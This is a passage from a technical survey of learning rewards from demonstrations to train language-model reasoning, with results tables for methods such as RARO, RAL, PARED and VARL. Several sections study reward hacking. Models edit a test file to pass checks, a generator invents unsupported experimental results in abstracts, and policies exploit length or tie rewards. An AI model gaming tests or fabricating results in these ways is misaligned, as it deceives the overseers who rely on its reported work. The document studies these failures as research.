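|---|---|---|
| Expert answer | 1 | 0 |
| Policy answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

These values are for the two math tasks. The critic's expected reward is highest when it calls a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. The policy then gets a steady reward of 0.6 for two equally good answers instead of a random 0 or 1. For poetry, the critic's reward for a tie is only 0.5, which is never higher than the expected reward for its best guess. The maximum-likelihood derivation above covers only the version with single answers, so it motivates the pairwise critic but doesn't prove what that critic optimizes.

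RARO uses a single set of weights for both policy and critic, and each GRPO batch contains outputs from both roles. Half of the critic's comparisons come from a replay buffer. Like Ma and colleagues' pool, the buffer prevents forgetting, but it keeps all earlier answers. Each training step takes 15% to 32% longer than with RLVR, and RARO also needs more steps because the critic first has to learn to tell the answers apart.

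### How RARO compares with its baselines

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models that had no prior training in long reasoning on three tasks: Countdown, DeepMath and poetry writing. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24, and the demonstrations are GPT-5's solutions. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 math problems. For poetry, GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each of about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's collection, and the original poem is the demonstration. GPT-5 also judged the poems, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which it chose the model's poem over the original.

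Besides SFT, three baselines used no verifier. Rationalization has the untrained model write reasoning for each expert answer, then applies SFT to the reasoning and answer together. Iterative DPO trains the model for up to three rounds to favor the expert answer over its own. RL-Logit rewards a trace for making the expert answer more probable, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues do.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B (%) | DeepMath, 1.5B (%) | DeepMath, 7B (%) | Poetry win rate, 7B (%) |
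|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 35.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Rationalization | 12.5 | 34.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4 | 33.0 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| RL-Logit | 2.2 | 37.7 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| RLVR | 57.7 | 50.9 | 66.2 | not possible |

RARO beat the best verifier-free baseline by 13.7 points on Countdown, and by 8.2 on DeepMath and 19.1 on poetry, both at 7B. It nearly matched RLVR on Countdown, but on DeepMath it achieved only 55% to 60% of RLVR's improvement over the untrained model, at all three model sizes.

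On Countdown, the RARO model learned to use its chain of thought. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096, although it had trained with a limit of 2,048. The SFT model stayed at 40.7% at every limit, so RARO was worse than SFT with 256 tokens and needed about 512 to match it.

On DeepMath, RARO had the same information as RLVR, because its demonstrations are final answers such as "y = x" and RLVR's verifier checks against the same answers. Cai and colleagues also prompt the math critic to pick the correct answer rather than the expert's. In one example they print, the critic solves a double integral itself and picks the answer that matches its result. These experiments show that a model can learn to check answers well enough to train itself. They are weaker evidence that it can infer from demonstrations what makes an answer good, since the prompt already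 gives correctness as the criterion.

RL-Logit may have been a weak baseline. Cai and colleagues tried two variants of it and reported the better result. One variant sets a minimum reward, which applies whenever the probability of the expert answer falls below about 1 in 22,000. Practically any poem is far less probable than that, whatever the trace, so on poetry this variant gives every trace the same reward. The other variant has no minimum. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' findings suggest that a log-probability reward without a minimum could do better on math, though probably not on poetry.

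A much simpler reward achieves part of RARO's gain. Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, trained a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and a reward for textual similarity to the expert answer. The model scored 45.1% on Countdown and 38.5% on DeepMath, compared with RARO's 54.4% and 41.3%. Their own variant of GRPO, with the same kind of reward, raised the model's poetry score from 35.0 to 68.0 out of 100. RARO scored 67.8 with a model of that size. The poetry comparison is rough, because Hernandez and colleagues seem to have used a different judge. The clearest advantage of RARO's critic over a similarity reward is on Countdown, where many different expressions are correct, so similarity to one of them is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

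The poetry results also depend entirely on GPT-5's judgments. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that an 8B model trained against one language-model judge can learn patterns that earn undeserved high scores from stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. RARO didn't train against GPT-5, but its critic could have rewarded similar patterns. During training on poetry, the policy's reward, the critic's reward and the validation score all oscillated, although the validation score rose overall.

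### Which parts of RARO matter

Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time and retrained the 1.5B model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3 |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 |
| No tie option | 38.6 |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic doesn't reason | 35.9 |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points from the choice of test questions alone, so the first two changes may have made no real difference. The other three lowered the score by 4 to 6 points.

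Without reasoning, the critic ended up calling every comparison a tie. Ties earn a reward, so a critic that can't identify the expert answer more than 55% of the time gets the most reward by always choosing a tie. The policy then gets the same reward for every answer and stops learning. Its accuracy was still 35.9%, compared with 29.6% for the untrained model, probably because Cai and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, which may date from before the collapse.

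Even the working critic called a tie in about 70% of comparisons after 150 steps. The final model solved only 41% of the test problems, so many of these ties probably involved a wrong answer, for which the policy still received a reward of 0.6. This might help explain why RARO remains well behind RLVR on DeepMath. The critic's verdicts were still useful after training. When the 7B model wrote 16 answers and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

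### Reinforced Adversarial Learning: a separate and larger judge

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) presents Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), in which a separate discriminator, called the judge, scores one answer at a time. The judge receives the question and the answer but never the reasoning, and it outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The probability it assigns to A is the generator's only reward. RAL gives zero reward to any output that doesn't follow the required format and excludes it from the judge's training data, so that no reasoning can leak into that data.

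RARO's critic chooses a verdict and learns from a reward for correct verdicts, whereas RAL's judge trains with the usual classification loss. RAL's reward can therefore vary with the judge's confidence. RAL's judge doesn't reason, and RARO's critic was useless without reasoning, but RAL's judge can be much larger than the generator. In the Countdown experiment, the generator has 1.7 billion parameters and the largest judge has 32 billion.

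RAL uses an update gate to keep the judge from becoming much better than the generator too early. The gate tracks a moving average of the judge's accuracy on new batches and skips the judge's update when this average exceeds 75% (90% for multiplication), which gives the generator time to improve. It skips at most 50 updates in a row (20 for multiplication).

Bou and colleagues tested RAL on three tasks with exact answers, using a verifier only to measure the results. The first is to multiply two four-digit numbers. The second, Countdown-Code, is a version of Countdown in which the model writes its expression into a Python file and another file tests it. The third is a chemistry task in which the model works out a molecule's formula from a line of text that encodes its structure. All the models were from the Qwen3 family.

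| Training | Multiplication (accuracy, %) | Countdown-Code (reward) | Chemical formulas (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.5 | 0.449 | 94.5 |
| Verifier | 93.8 | 0.858 | 67.9 |
| Verifier and judge | 92.5 | 0.854 | 77.6 |
| RAL, judge as large as generator | 86.1 | 0.718 | 77.3 |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9 | 0.878 | 81.6 |

The generators had 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the larger judges had 4, 32 and 32 billion. The "verifier and judge" baseline multiplies the verifier's reward by the reward from a judge the same size as the generator. In Countdown-Code, a well-formed but wrong submission still receives a reward of 0.2.

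On multiplication and Countdown-Code, RAL matched training with a verifier only when the judge was larger than the generator. On Countdown-Code, performance plateaued or declined with smaller judges. RAL came close to the two verifier baselines with the 14B judge and passed both after 4,000 steps with the 32B judge. The rewards of larger judges also tracked numerical error more closely. A wrong expression close to the target tended to score higher than one far from it, although the judge had only learned to distinguish reference answers from generated ones.

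This partial credit may explain the chemistry result. If all eight of the generator's answers to a prompt are wrong, a binary verifier gives them the same reward and GRPO learns nothing from the group, but the judge can still rank them. It would therefore be fairer to compare the judge with a verifier that gives partial credit for the number of correct atoms.

The evidence that RAL outperforms RLVR is weak. RAL trained for longer than the baselines, and Bou and colleagues reported each model's best result on the held-out questions, so RAL had more chances to get a high score by luck. On Countdown-Code, its lead of 0.02 is smaller than the 95% margin of error of about 0.024 on each score. The evidence that RAL comes close to RLVR on these tasks seems much stronger.

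The comparison with SFT is also uneven, since the SFT models had to answer without reasoning. A 0.6B model that must write an eight-digit product without intermediate steps will nearly always fail, so the 0.5% score is due more to the lack of those steps than to imitation. On chemical formulas, where reasoning matters less, SFT beat every reinforcement learning method by more than 12 points.

The prompt also helps RAL's judge. For Countdown-Code, it lists the rules for a valid solution and indicates whether the submission changed the test file. Editing this file would let the generator pass with a wrong expression. Bou and colleagues observed little such editing but don't give a rate. None of the reference solutions changes the file, so the judge could easily learn to give edited submissions a low score. Cheating was more common in experiments on VARL, a related method that also uses a verifier,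 but the model in those experiments had first been trained on examples of cheating.

### Scientific abstracts without a verifier

In two further experiments, Bou and colleagues used texts that no program can check. In the first, the generator had to write a plausible research abstract on any subject. The reference abstracts were all biomedical, but nothing in the generator's prompt indicated this. Under RAL, almost all of its abstracts became biomedical, and they remained varied. For comparison, Bou and colleagues trained another generator to fool a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which saw a real abstract beside each generated one and had been told that the real ones were biomedical. Of this generator's final 128 abstracts, 125 were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters.

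In the second experiment, a 32B generator received the title of a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and wrote an abstract for it. The judge had 235 billion parameters. Its training data included earlier generated abstracts, and the rewards came from a slowly updated copy of the judge. People with a biomedical PhD or studying for one then saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and had to pick out the generated one. Five language models did the same. The table shows how often they picked the real abstract by mistake:

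| Writer | Human evaluators (%) | Language models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55 | 35 |
| Generator before training | 44 | at most 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 0 |

Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the human evaluators could not reliably recognize RAL's abstracts. But the untrained generator already fooled them 44% of the time, and RAL's result has a 95% margin of error of 9 points, which leaves some doubt about how much RAL added. The gain was much clearer when language models were the evaluators, and none of them was the judge that RAL trained against.

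The untrained 32B model fooled people more often than three frontier models did. The test measures resemblance to a real grant abstract, not scientific quality. Real abstracts often describe preliminary results, and RAL taught the generator to include them too. One of its abstracts claims that a new treatment outperformed a leading drug candidate in mice with kidney injury, but the generator had received only a title and had no such data. An honest abstract without results would probably have been easier to recognize as generated, and so would have received a lower reward.

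### What "imitation" covers here

RARO and RAL imitate only the answer. They train the reasoning by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the answer alone. They have to hide the reasoning from the discriminator, because the demonstrations contain none and its presence would reveal which answer came from the policy.

The formula for the best policy makes the separation precise. For traces and answers together, it becomes

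$$\pi^*(z, a \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z, a \mid q)\, e^{r(a,q)/\beta}}{Z(q)}.$$

Dividing this by $\pi^*(a \mid q)$ gives $\pi^*(z \mid a, q) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid a, q)$. For any given answer, each trace is as likely as it was under the reference model. The demonstrations determine which answers become more common but not what reasoning should accompany them.

Suppose the reference model works carefully 10% of the time and is then right in 90% of cases. Otherwise it guesses and is right in 10% of cases. Half of its right answers then come from careful work and half from lucky guesses, and both earn the same reward. In the ideal solution, half of the right answers would still follow a guess. A real model can't reach this solution because it can't choose to guess correctly. It can get more right answers only by working carefully more often, which is why a reward for answers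 can teach reasoning. The reward encourages better reasoning only to the extent that the reasoning affects the answer.

In a RARO trace for Countdown, the model tries 20 expressions before it finds one that equals 24. Four of the attempts repeat earlier ones, and the model labels a result above 24 "too low" four times, twice when the result is 50. These mistakes don't lower its reward because the final expression is correct. RARO's critic is also rewarded for its verdict and not its reasons, and its published comparison of two poems is barely coherent.

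Bou and colleagues report that RAL's traces for grant abstracts became more specific and more closely related to the final text during training, though they inspected only some of the traces. Such traces would help the generator, since planning an abstract can improve it. But the objective doesn't require a trace to state the model's actual reasons for an answer. Hernandez and colleagues warn that scoring only the final answer can encourage reasoning that has little connection to the computation that produced the answer. RLVR has the same weakness, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues.

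A developer who also wants the model to imitate human reasoning needs examples of it. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such examples and scores the individual tokens of a reasoning trace. It also treats the policy's own traces as good examples when they reach the expert's answer, because a discriminator that only separates expert traces from the policy's tends to learn differences in style.

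## What the learned rewards measure and how they are exploited

A discriminator is trained to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's answers. Its score reflects quality only to the extent that the demonstrations are better, and any other difference between the two also affects it. Suppose that 90% of the demonstrations are correct and 90% contain bullet points, while 60% of the policy's answers are correct and 10% contain bullet points. If the two properties are independent, the best possible discriminator gives correct answers log odds of being a demonstration that are 1.79 higher than those of wrong answers, while bullet points raise the log odds by 4.39. A wrong answer with bullet points therefore gets a higher reward than a correct answer without them.

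The policy then learns to write bullet points. Once it uses them 90% of the time, they no longer affect a retrained discriminator's score, while correctness still adds 1.79. Retraining removes a shortcut that the policy can copy. If the two sources differ in a way the policy can't copy, such as a subtle habit of a much larger model, a real discriminator can keep separating them almost perfectly, and little in its training pushes it to learn about quality. Retraining also can't help a developer who freezes the discriminator or uses it to choose among finished answers.

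### Length and authorship as shortcuts

Discriminators often use length as a shortcut. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a story-writing model against a discriminator that read the full text. The discriminator relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Presumably the model's stories grew longer than the human ones, the discriminator learned to penalize the extra length, and the cycle repeated. Training was steadier when the discriminator received only a short description of each story's plot, characters and style.

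Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, roughly measure how much a discriminator depends on which model wrote an answer. Their demonstrations are GPT-5.1 answers suited to either an adult or a child, and the policy's answers came from GPT-OSS-20B. The AUC, which is the probability that a random demonstration scores higher than a random policy answer, was about 0.87 (chance is 0.5). When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the instructions for the demonstrations and one with a neutral prompt, the AUC was only 0.68. Much of the original separation therefore seems to come from differences between the two models and not from the behavior that the demonstrations were meant to teach. Some of those differences may be differences in quality.

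Choosing among several answers from one model is a stricter test of the reward, because the answers can't be separated by which model wrote them. Wiliński and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B write 16 answers to each prompt and compared the one with the highest reward to another picked at random. A language-model judge preferred the highest-reward answer in 58% of comparisons, excluding ties. The researchers suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much. The result is also consistent with a reward that tracks whether GPT-5.1 wrote an answer more closely than whether the answer is good.

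### Comparing two versions of the same model

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, propose a fix that changes which texts the discriminator compares. They call the general approach Alignment from Demonstrations. They first fine-tune a model on the demonstrations, then train the discriminator to distinguish the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. The two sets of answers are similar in most ways, so the discriminator has fewer irrelevant differences to rely on.

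Their argument also implies a problem for adversarial training. They expect a discriminator to be most misleading when it compares the demonstrations with the fine-tuned model, because SFT has already closed much of the quality gap and the remaining differences are mostly the demonstrator's habits. Methods such as GAD make this same comparison after their SFT warm-up.

Sun and van der Schaar took prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and used GPT-4's answers as demonstrations. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for harmlessness and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness. They then used the learned reward to pick the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model, and scored the chosen answers with publicly available reward models. The discriminator that compared the two model versions did better than either discriminator that used the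 demonstrations directly.

GPT-4 judged answers selected by the demonstration-based reward better than ordinary answers from the fine-tuned model in 68% of harmlessness comparisons and worse in 18%. For helpfulness, they won 93% and lost 3%. Answers selected by a reward model trained on human preferences did worse than those selected by the demonstration-based reward on harmlessness, winning 23% of comparisons and losing 42%, but slightly better on helpfulness, winning 38% and losing 32%. GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, so some of the gain may come from a bias toward its own style.

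The formula for the best discriminator shows what this reward measures. Its log odds are

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. The reward is therefore the amount by which SFT made an answer more likely, and selecting for it pushes further in the direction in which SFT already moved the model. If SFT also taught a bad habit, the reward favors that habit. A developer can compute this ratio directly from the two models, without training a discriminator. The four reward models that Sun and van der Schaar compare don't include it, so it is unclear whether the discriminator adds anything beyond smoothing. They also used the reward only to select answers, which puts much less pressure on its flaws than training a policy to maximize it.

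### Labeling reasoning by its answer

Another fix keeps the demonstrations but stops labelling text by whether the expert or the policy wrote it. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar present R-AIRL, which adds the policy's own reasoning traces to the positive examples when they reach the expert's answer. The negative examples are the policy's other traces and expert traces into which the researchers inserted errors. Both the positive and negative examples therefore include text from the expert and the policy.

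R-AIRL's labels are close to those RLVR uses, because an answer that matches the expert's final answer is correct whenever the expert is right. Its reward tracks correctness largely because the labels already indicate which answers are correct. The method wouldn't carry over easily to essays, because two good essays seldom agree word for word.

Fanconi and colleagues trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on grade-school math (GSM8K), medical questions and a broad test of academic knowledge. With the best of three settings for each pairing of model and dataset, R-AIRL was more accurate than SFT in seven of nine cases. On GSM8K it scored 81–90%, compared with 67–77% for SFT. In the other six cases, its scores ranged from 3.9 points below SFT's to 2.5 points above, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points.

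Depending on the setting, the discriminator scores a trace once at the end, every 15 tokens or at every token. A single score at the end worked best in seven cases. With a score for every token, Qwen2.5-7B reached 38% on GSM8K, compared with 70% for SFT. In one set of training curves, the learned reward rose without lasting gains in accuracy. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator's errors on single tokens, which make the reward noisier.

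The same reward was still useful for choosing among that model's answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 38% to 56%, the largest gain in the experiment. A reward can rank existing answers fairly well and still be a poor training signal, because training can move the policy toward answers that the discriminator scores wrongly. Selection improved accuracy in 26 of 27 combinations of model, task and setting. These gains are better evidence than a high AUC that the reward captures quality, because each choice was among answers from a single model.

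Fanconi and colleagues also inserted one wrong number or operator into correct solutions and looked for the largest drop in reward from one token to the next. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this drop was within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Their headline figure of 86% uses wider intervals, for which the chance rate is 56%. The discriminator may be less accurate on a model's own mistakes, because the inserted errors resemble its training data, which included expert traces with inserted errors.

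### Restricting the reward to readable features

Wiliński and colleagues' method, Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations (PARED), gives the discriminator only eight numbers for each answer: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the shares of five automatically identified topics, and the length. The discriminator, a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products, estimates whether the answer is a demonstration. A developer can inspect its coefficients to see what the reward favors.

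This restriction rules out most shortcuts, but it also means that the reward can't detect any quality the eight features miss. Two of the features are already judgments of quality, so the demonstrations determine mainly how the reward should weigh and combine them. Wiliński and colleagues therefore also trained a model on the plain average of the two scores. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred each model's answers to those of the original model, excluding ties:

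| Training | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Gemma 3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0 | 54.2 |
| SFT, then average of the two scores | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8 | 61.8 |

PARED was the best method for Qwen, but for Gemma the plain average was better by 14 points. Learning the weights from demonstrations therefore does not always work better than choosing them by hand.

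PARED's success on Qwen also doesn't come from closer imitation. After SFT, the distribution of the eight features was already close to that of the demonstrations, at a distance of 0.0075. By the last measurement during PARED training, the distance had grown to 0.0236, even though the judge preferred the resulting answers. The answers also became somewhat longer, which may have influenced the judge.

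### Freezing the reward

PARED normally refits its discriminator to the policy's recent answers. To measure the effect of refitting, Wiliński and colleagues kept the first discriminator fixed while they trained the fine-tuned Qwen model for 1,250 steps. They also repeated both versions without the length feature:

| Discriminator | Mean length, first 50 steps (tokens) | Mean length, last 50 steps (tokens) | Final AUC | Win rate (%) | Win rate without length feature (%) |
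|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 574 | 1,480 | 0.08 | 58.1 | 83.7 |
| Refitted | 553 | 648 | 0.54 | 85.8 | 84.6 |

Under the frozen reward, the policy wrote answers almost three times as long as the demonstrations, which average 532 tokens. The discriminator scored these answers above the demonstrations in about 92% of pairs, but the policy's win rate fell below the 79% that SFT alone had reached. This happened partly because the frozen discriminator had large positive weights on length, although interactions with other features also mattered.

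It is odd for a reward to favor length when the demonstrations are no longer than the policy's answers. One possible reason is that SFT had left the discriminator almost nothing to learn. The refitted run began with the same fitting procedure, and its initial AUC was only 0.52. The initial coefficients may therefore have reflected small accidental differences that mattered once the policy pushed length far beyond the range of the data. When training began from the original model, the initial AUC was 0.83, and freezing the discriminator caused no large increase in length. This fits Sun and van der Schaar's warning about comparing demonstrations with a model already fine-tuned on them.

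Without the length feature, frozen and refitted discriminators gave almost the same win rates. So a frozen reward won't necessarily fail within 1,250 steps if the developer has removed the feature that the policy would exploit, but it is hard to know in advance which feature that is. The frozen discriminator in the GAD experiments, which read the full text, also led to very long answers.

Both experiments used fairly small models and short training runs, so they don't show whether a frozen reward without an obvious weakness would hold up under much longer optimization, or whether a more capable policy would find subtler exploits. Refitting suppressed the growth in length here, but neither experiment planted other kinds of exploit to test whether refitting would suppress those too.

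### Multiplying the reward by a verifier's verdict

Damani and colleagues use the discriminator to supplement a verifier instead of replacing it. In their method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), output $y$ for prompt $x$ earns

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes}] \cdot D(\phi(y), x).$$

The first factor is 1 if the output passes the verifier and 0 otherwise. $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the output is a demonstration, and $\phi$ selects the part or description of the output that the discriminator receives. The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass, so it doesn't use capacity to detect failures that the verifier already rejects.

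Other methods use the log odds of $D$ as the reward, but this is unsuitable when the reward is multiplied by a pass/fail score. A passing output with $D = 0.2$ would receive −1.39, less than the 0 for a failed one, so the policy would learn to fail. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, avoids this problem but has no upper limit, so a few outputs can dominate an update. Using $D$ as the reward avoids both problems because it stays between 0 and 1.

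If the discriminator is ideal and the policy passes a share $\alpha$ of the time, the average reward is

$$\alpha\left(\frac12 - \frac14 \sum_z \frac{\big(p_{\text{demo}}(z)-p_{\text{pass}}(z)\big)^2}{p_{\text{demo}}(z)+p_{\text{pass}}(z)}\right),$$

where $z = \phi(y)$ and $p_{\text{pass}}$ is the distribution of $z$ among the policy's passing outputs. (Damani and colleagues write the formula with the distribution over all outputs, which is correct only if passing is independent of $z$.) The sum is the same divergence that SequenceMatch uses. The average reward reaches its maximum of ½ when the policy always passes and its outputs match the demonstrations.

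VARL can favor a policy that gives up some accuracy to resemble the demonstrations more closely. A policy that passes 90% of the time with an average $D$ of 0.3 earns 0.27, while one that passes 60% of the time with an average $D$ of 0.5 earns 0.30. Damani and colleagues describe correctness as the primary objective, but that holds only for single outputs, where a failure can never earn more than a pass.

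### Small bug fixes and less uniform stories

The bug-fixing experiment used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with a human fix. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, reasoned before it wrote the corrected program, and the discriminator received the program without the reasoning. VARL raised the share of fixes that passed all tests from 50% to 65%, about the same as RLVR did. But the model trained with RLVR often rewrote the program from scratch, despite instructions not to, while VARL's edits closely matched human edits in size.

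A version with only the discriminator's reward also kept edits small but did not improve accuracy. The human fixes pass the tests and about half of the model's initially did not, so the discriminator could have used correctness to tell them apart. It apparently didn't learn to judge correctness well enough to guide training, probably because small edits are visible in the text, whereas judging correctness requires working out what the program does. RARO's critic and RAL's larger judges did learn to recognize correct answers on math tasks. Whether a learned reward captures quality therefore depends on how hard it is for the particular discriminator to detect quality.

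For stories, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 25,000 popular stories from a Reddit forum. The "verifier" was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, that compared each generated story with a human one, so its verdict was subjective. GPT-5.5 judged the final results. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. RLVR's win rate was slightly higher, but its stories became much more alike. More than half of RLVR's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none under the other methods.

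The discriminator penalizes this kind of uniformity. If 10% of human stories and 50% of the policy's passing stories are ominous, and the discriminator judges only by tone, an ominous story gets $D = 0.17$ and any other gets 0.64. VARL's stories were closer to human ones on 15 features that GPT-5.5 labeled, including tone, pacing and genre. Several of these features overlap with the descriptions the discriminator received, so this test mainly confirms that VARL matches the properties it trains on.

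### Restraining a flawed verifier

The discriminator's effect on reward hacking was largest on Countdown-Code, where a model can pass by changing the test file instead of solving the arithmetic problem. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 10% of which contained such hacks, then trained it further with the flawed verifier. With RLVR, more than 96% of the model's outputs passed only by editing the test file. With VARL, this share was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as when training with a verifier that can't be hacked.

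VARL's model began to hack around step 30, but the rate soon fell back to almost zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that hacked outputs became so common that the discriminator learned to recognize them as the policy's. Multiplying the verdict by the discriminator's score $D$, instead of adding the two, can then make hacking less rewarding than an honest attempt. Suppose a hacked output passes and gets $D = 0.02$, while an honest attempt gets 0.5 and passes 20% of the time. With addition, the reward is 1.02 for hacking and 0.7 on average for an honest attempt. With multiplication, hacking gets 0.02 and an honest attempt averages 0.1. Damani and colleagues found that addition worked much less well on this task, though it made little difference to bug fixing.

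Their explanation shows why hacking fell but not why it stayed so low. Suppose the discriminator scores outputs only by whether the test file has changed. If half of the policy's passing outputs are hacks, a hack gets $D = 0.17$ and an honest solution 0.64. But if only 1% are hacks, a hack gets 0.91 and an honest solution 0.48, because hacks are now more common in the demonstrations than in the policy's outputs. An ideal discriminator would therefore encourage hacking until it was at least as common as in the demonstrations, but the observed rate was only 1%. Perhaps the policy was by then producing too few hacks to learn from, or the real discriminator had simply learned to penalize them, but a developer can't count on either.

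Adding a KL penalty to RLVR for moving away from the fine-tuned model did not prevent hacking. Damani and colleagues argue that such a penalty acts on single tokens, while hacking is a property of the whole output. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was too small. If the fine-tuned model hacks 1% of the time, making it hack every time adds only about 4.6 to the KL divergence. At their largest coefficient, 0.01, the penalty for this is only 0.046, while the reward rises from about 0.2 to 1. Cancelling that gain would take a coefficient of about 0.17, which could also hold back honest learning. The experiment does show that the discriminator is more selective than the KL penalty, since it penalized hacking without preventing a large gain in accuracy.

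The run was also short. With 128 prompts per step, one pass through the 15,000 training problems takes about 117 steps, far fewer than the 1,250 steps for which Wiliński and colleagues trained against their frozen reward. And changing the test file is an easy exploit to recognize, because the discriminator receives that file and most of the demonstrations leave it unchanged. A program that looks like a normal solution but passes weak tests by luck would satisfy both the verifier and the discriminator.

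## Whether the gains in diversity and robustness come from the new objective

Researchers credit IRL and adversarial imitation with more varied output, less overfitting, fewer compounding errors and better accuracy. These are separate claims, and each has a rival explanation that involves neither an inferred reward nor the matching of whole texts:

| Claimed gain | Rival explanation | Control that would help |
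|---|---|---|
| More varied output | A higher effective sampling temperature, or an entropy bonus | Compare methods across many temperatures |
| Less overfitting | Any mild regularizer | Tune other regularizers on the same data |
| Fewer compounding errors | Training on the model's own text, whatever the loss | Give every loss the same samples |
| Better accuracy | More computation per example | Give every method the same computing budget |

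Offline IQ-Learn uses no generated text and needs only moderately more compute than MLE, so the main alternative explanations for its gains are temperature, entropy and regularization. SequenceMatch and GAD generate text during training, so their gains could also come from that text or from the extra compute.

### Quality and diversity on one curve

The sampling temperature is a number that divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities. With logits of (2, 1, 0), the top token has a probability of 67% at temperature 1 and 87% at temperature 0.5. A lower temperature usually gives better but less varied text. If one model writes better text and another writes more varied text, a comparison at a single temperature can't show which training method is better, because changing the temperature might remove the difference.

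In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) sampled each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. This gives each model a curve, and one model is clearly better than another if its quality is higher at every level of diversity. By this test, models trained with maximum likelihood (MLE) beat the adversarial text models of the time.

Their results on SeqGAN's synthetic test, where lower scores are better, show how misleading a single point can be. SeqGAN scored 8.74, and the best of three later methods, an early form of IRL for text, scored 6.91. An MLE model scored 5.50 at temperature 0.4, and 4.58 near temperature zero, even though it then wrote the same sequence every time.

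Caccia and colleagues compared models trained on news sentences, measuring quality by BLEU, the overlap of generated sentences with real ones, and diversity by Self-BLEU, where a lower score means more diversity. At temperature 0.8, the MLE model did better on both measures than LeakGAN, a successor of SeqGAN, with a BLEU score of 0.32 against 0.27 and a Self-BLEU score of 0.41 against 0.51. They also built their own GAN from the best published techniques and gave it six times as many tuning trials as MLE. The best versions used a very small learning rate and a lot of MLE pretraining, so they probably stayed close to the MLE solution. Entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began, so some of the quality gains in earlier papers may have been equivalent to lowering the temperature.

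This result doesn't settle the matter for current methods, because the discriminators of 2018 had no large-scale pretraining, which TextGAIL's discriminator needed to recognize sensible story endings. But the result set a standard for later comparisons. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) used temperature sweeps and found its adversarial model, ScratchGAN, slightly better than MLE on a measure based on text embeddings, though the MLE samples appeared more diverse on another measure.

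Wulfmeier and colleagues also respond to Caccia and colleagues with temperature sweeps, in which IQ-Learn did better than MLE mainly at low temperatures. Temperature alone can't explain that advantage, because adjusting it never changes which token is most probable. Two models that differ only in temperature therefore write the same text as the temperature approaches zero, so IQ-Learn must have changed the ranking of some tokens. The sweeps don't show whether the look-ahead term did this by accounting for later text or by acting as an ordinary regularizer.

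### What Self-BLEU and token entropy miss

Self-BLEU compares short word sequences across a model's outputs, so two paraphrases of the same story count as different, and random words count as very diverse. BLEU has a related weakness as a measure of quality. When Caccia and colleagues tuned an MLE model to match the BLEU score of real news, its sentences were often incoherent. They got consistently good sentences only at a temperature where BLEU was about twice as high as for real text. A curve drawn from these two measures can rank models wrongly even if the temperature sweep is thorough.

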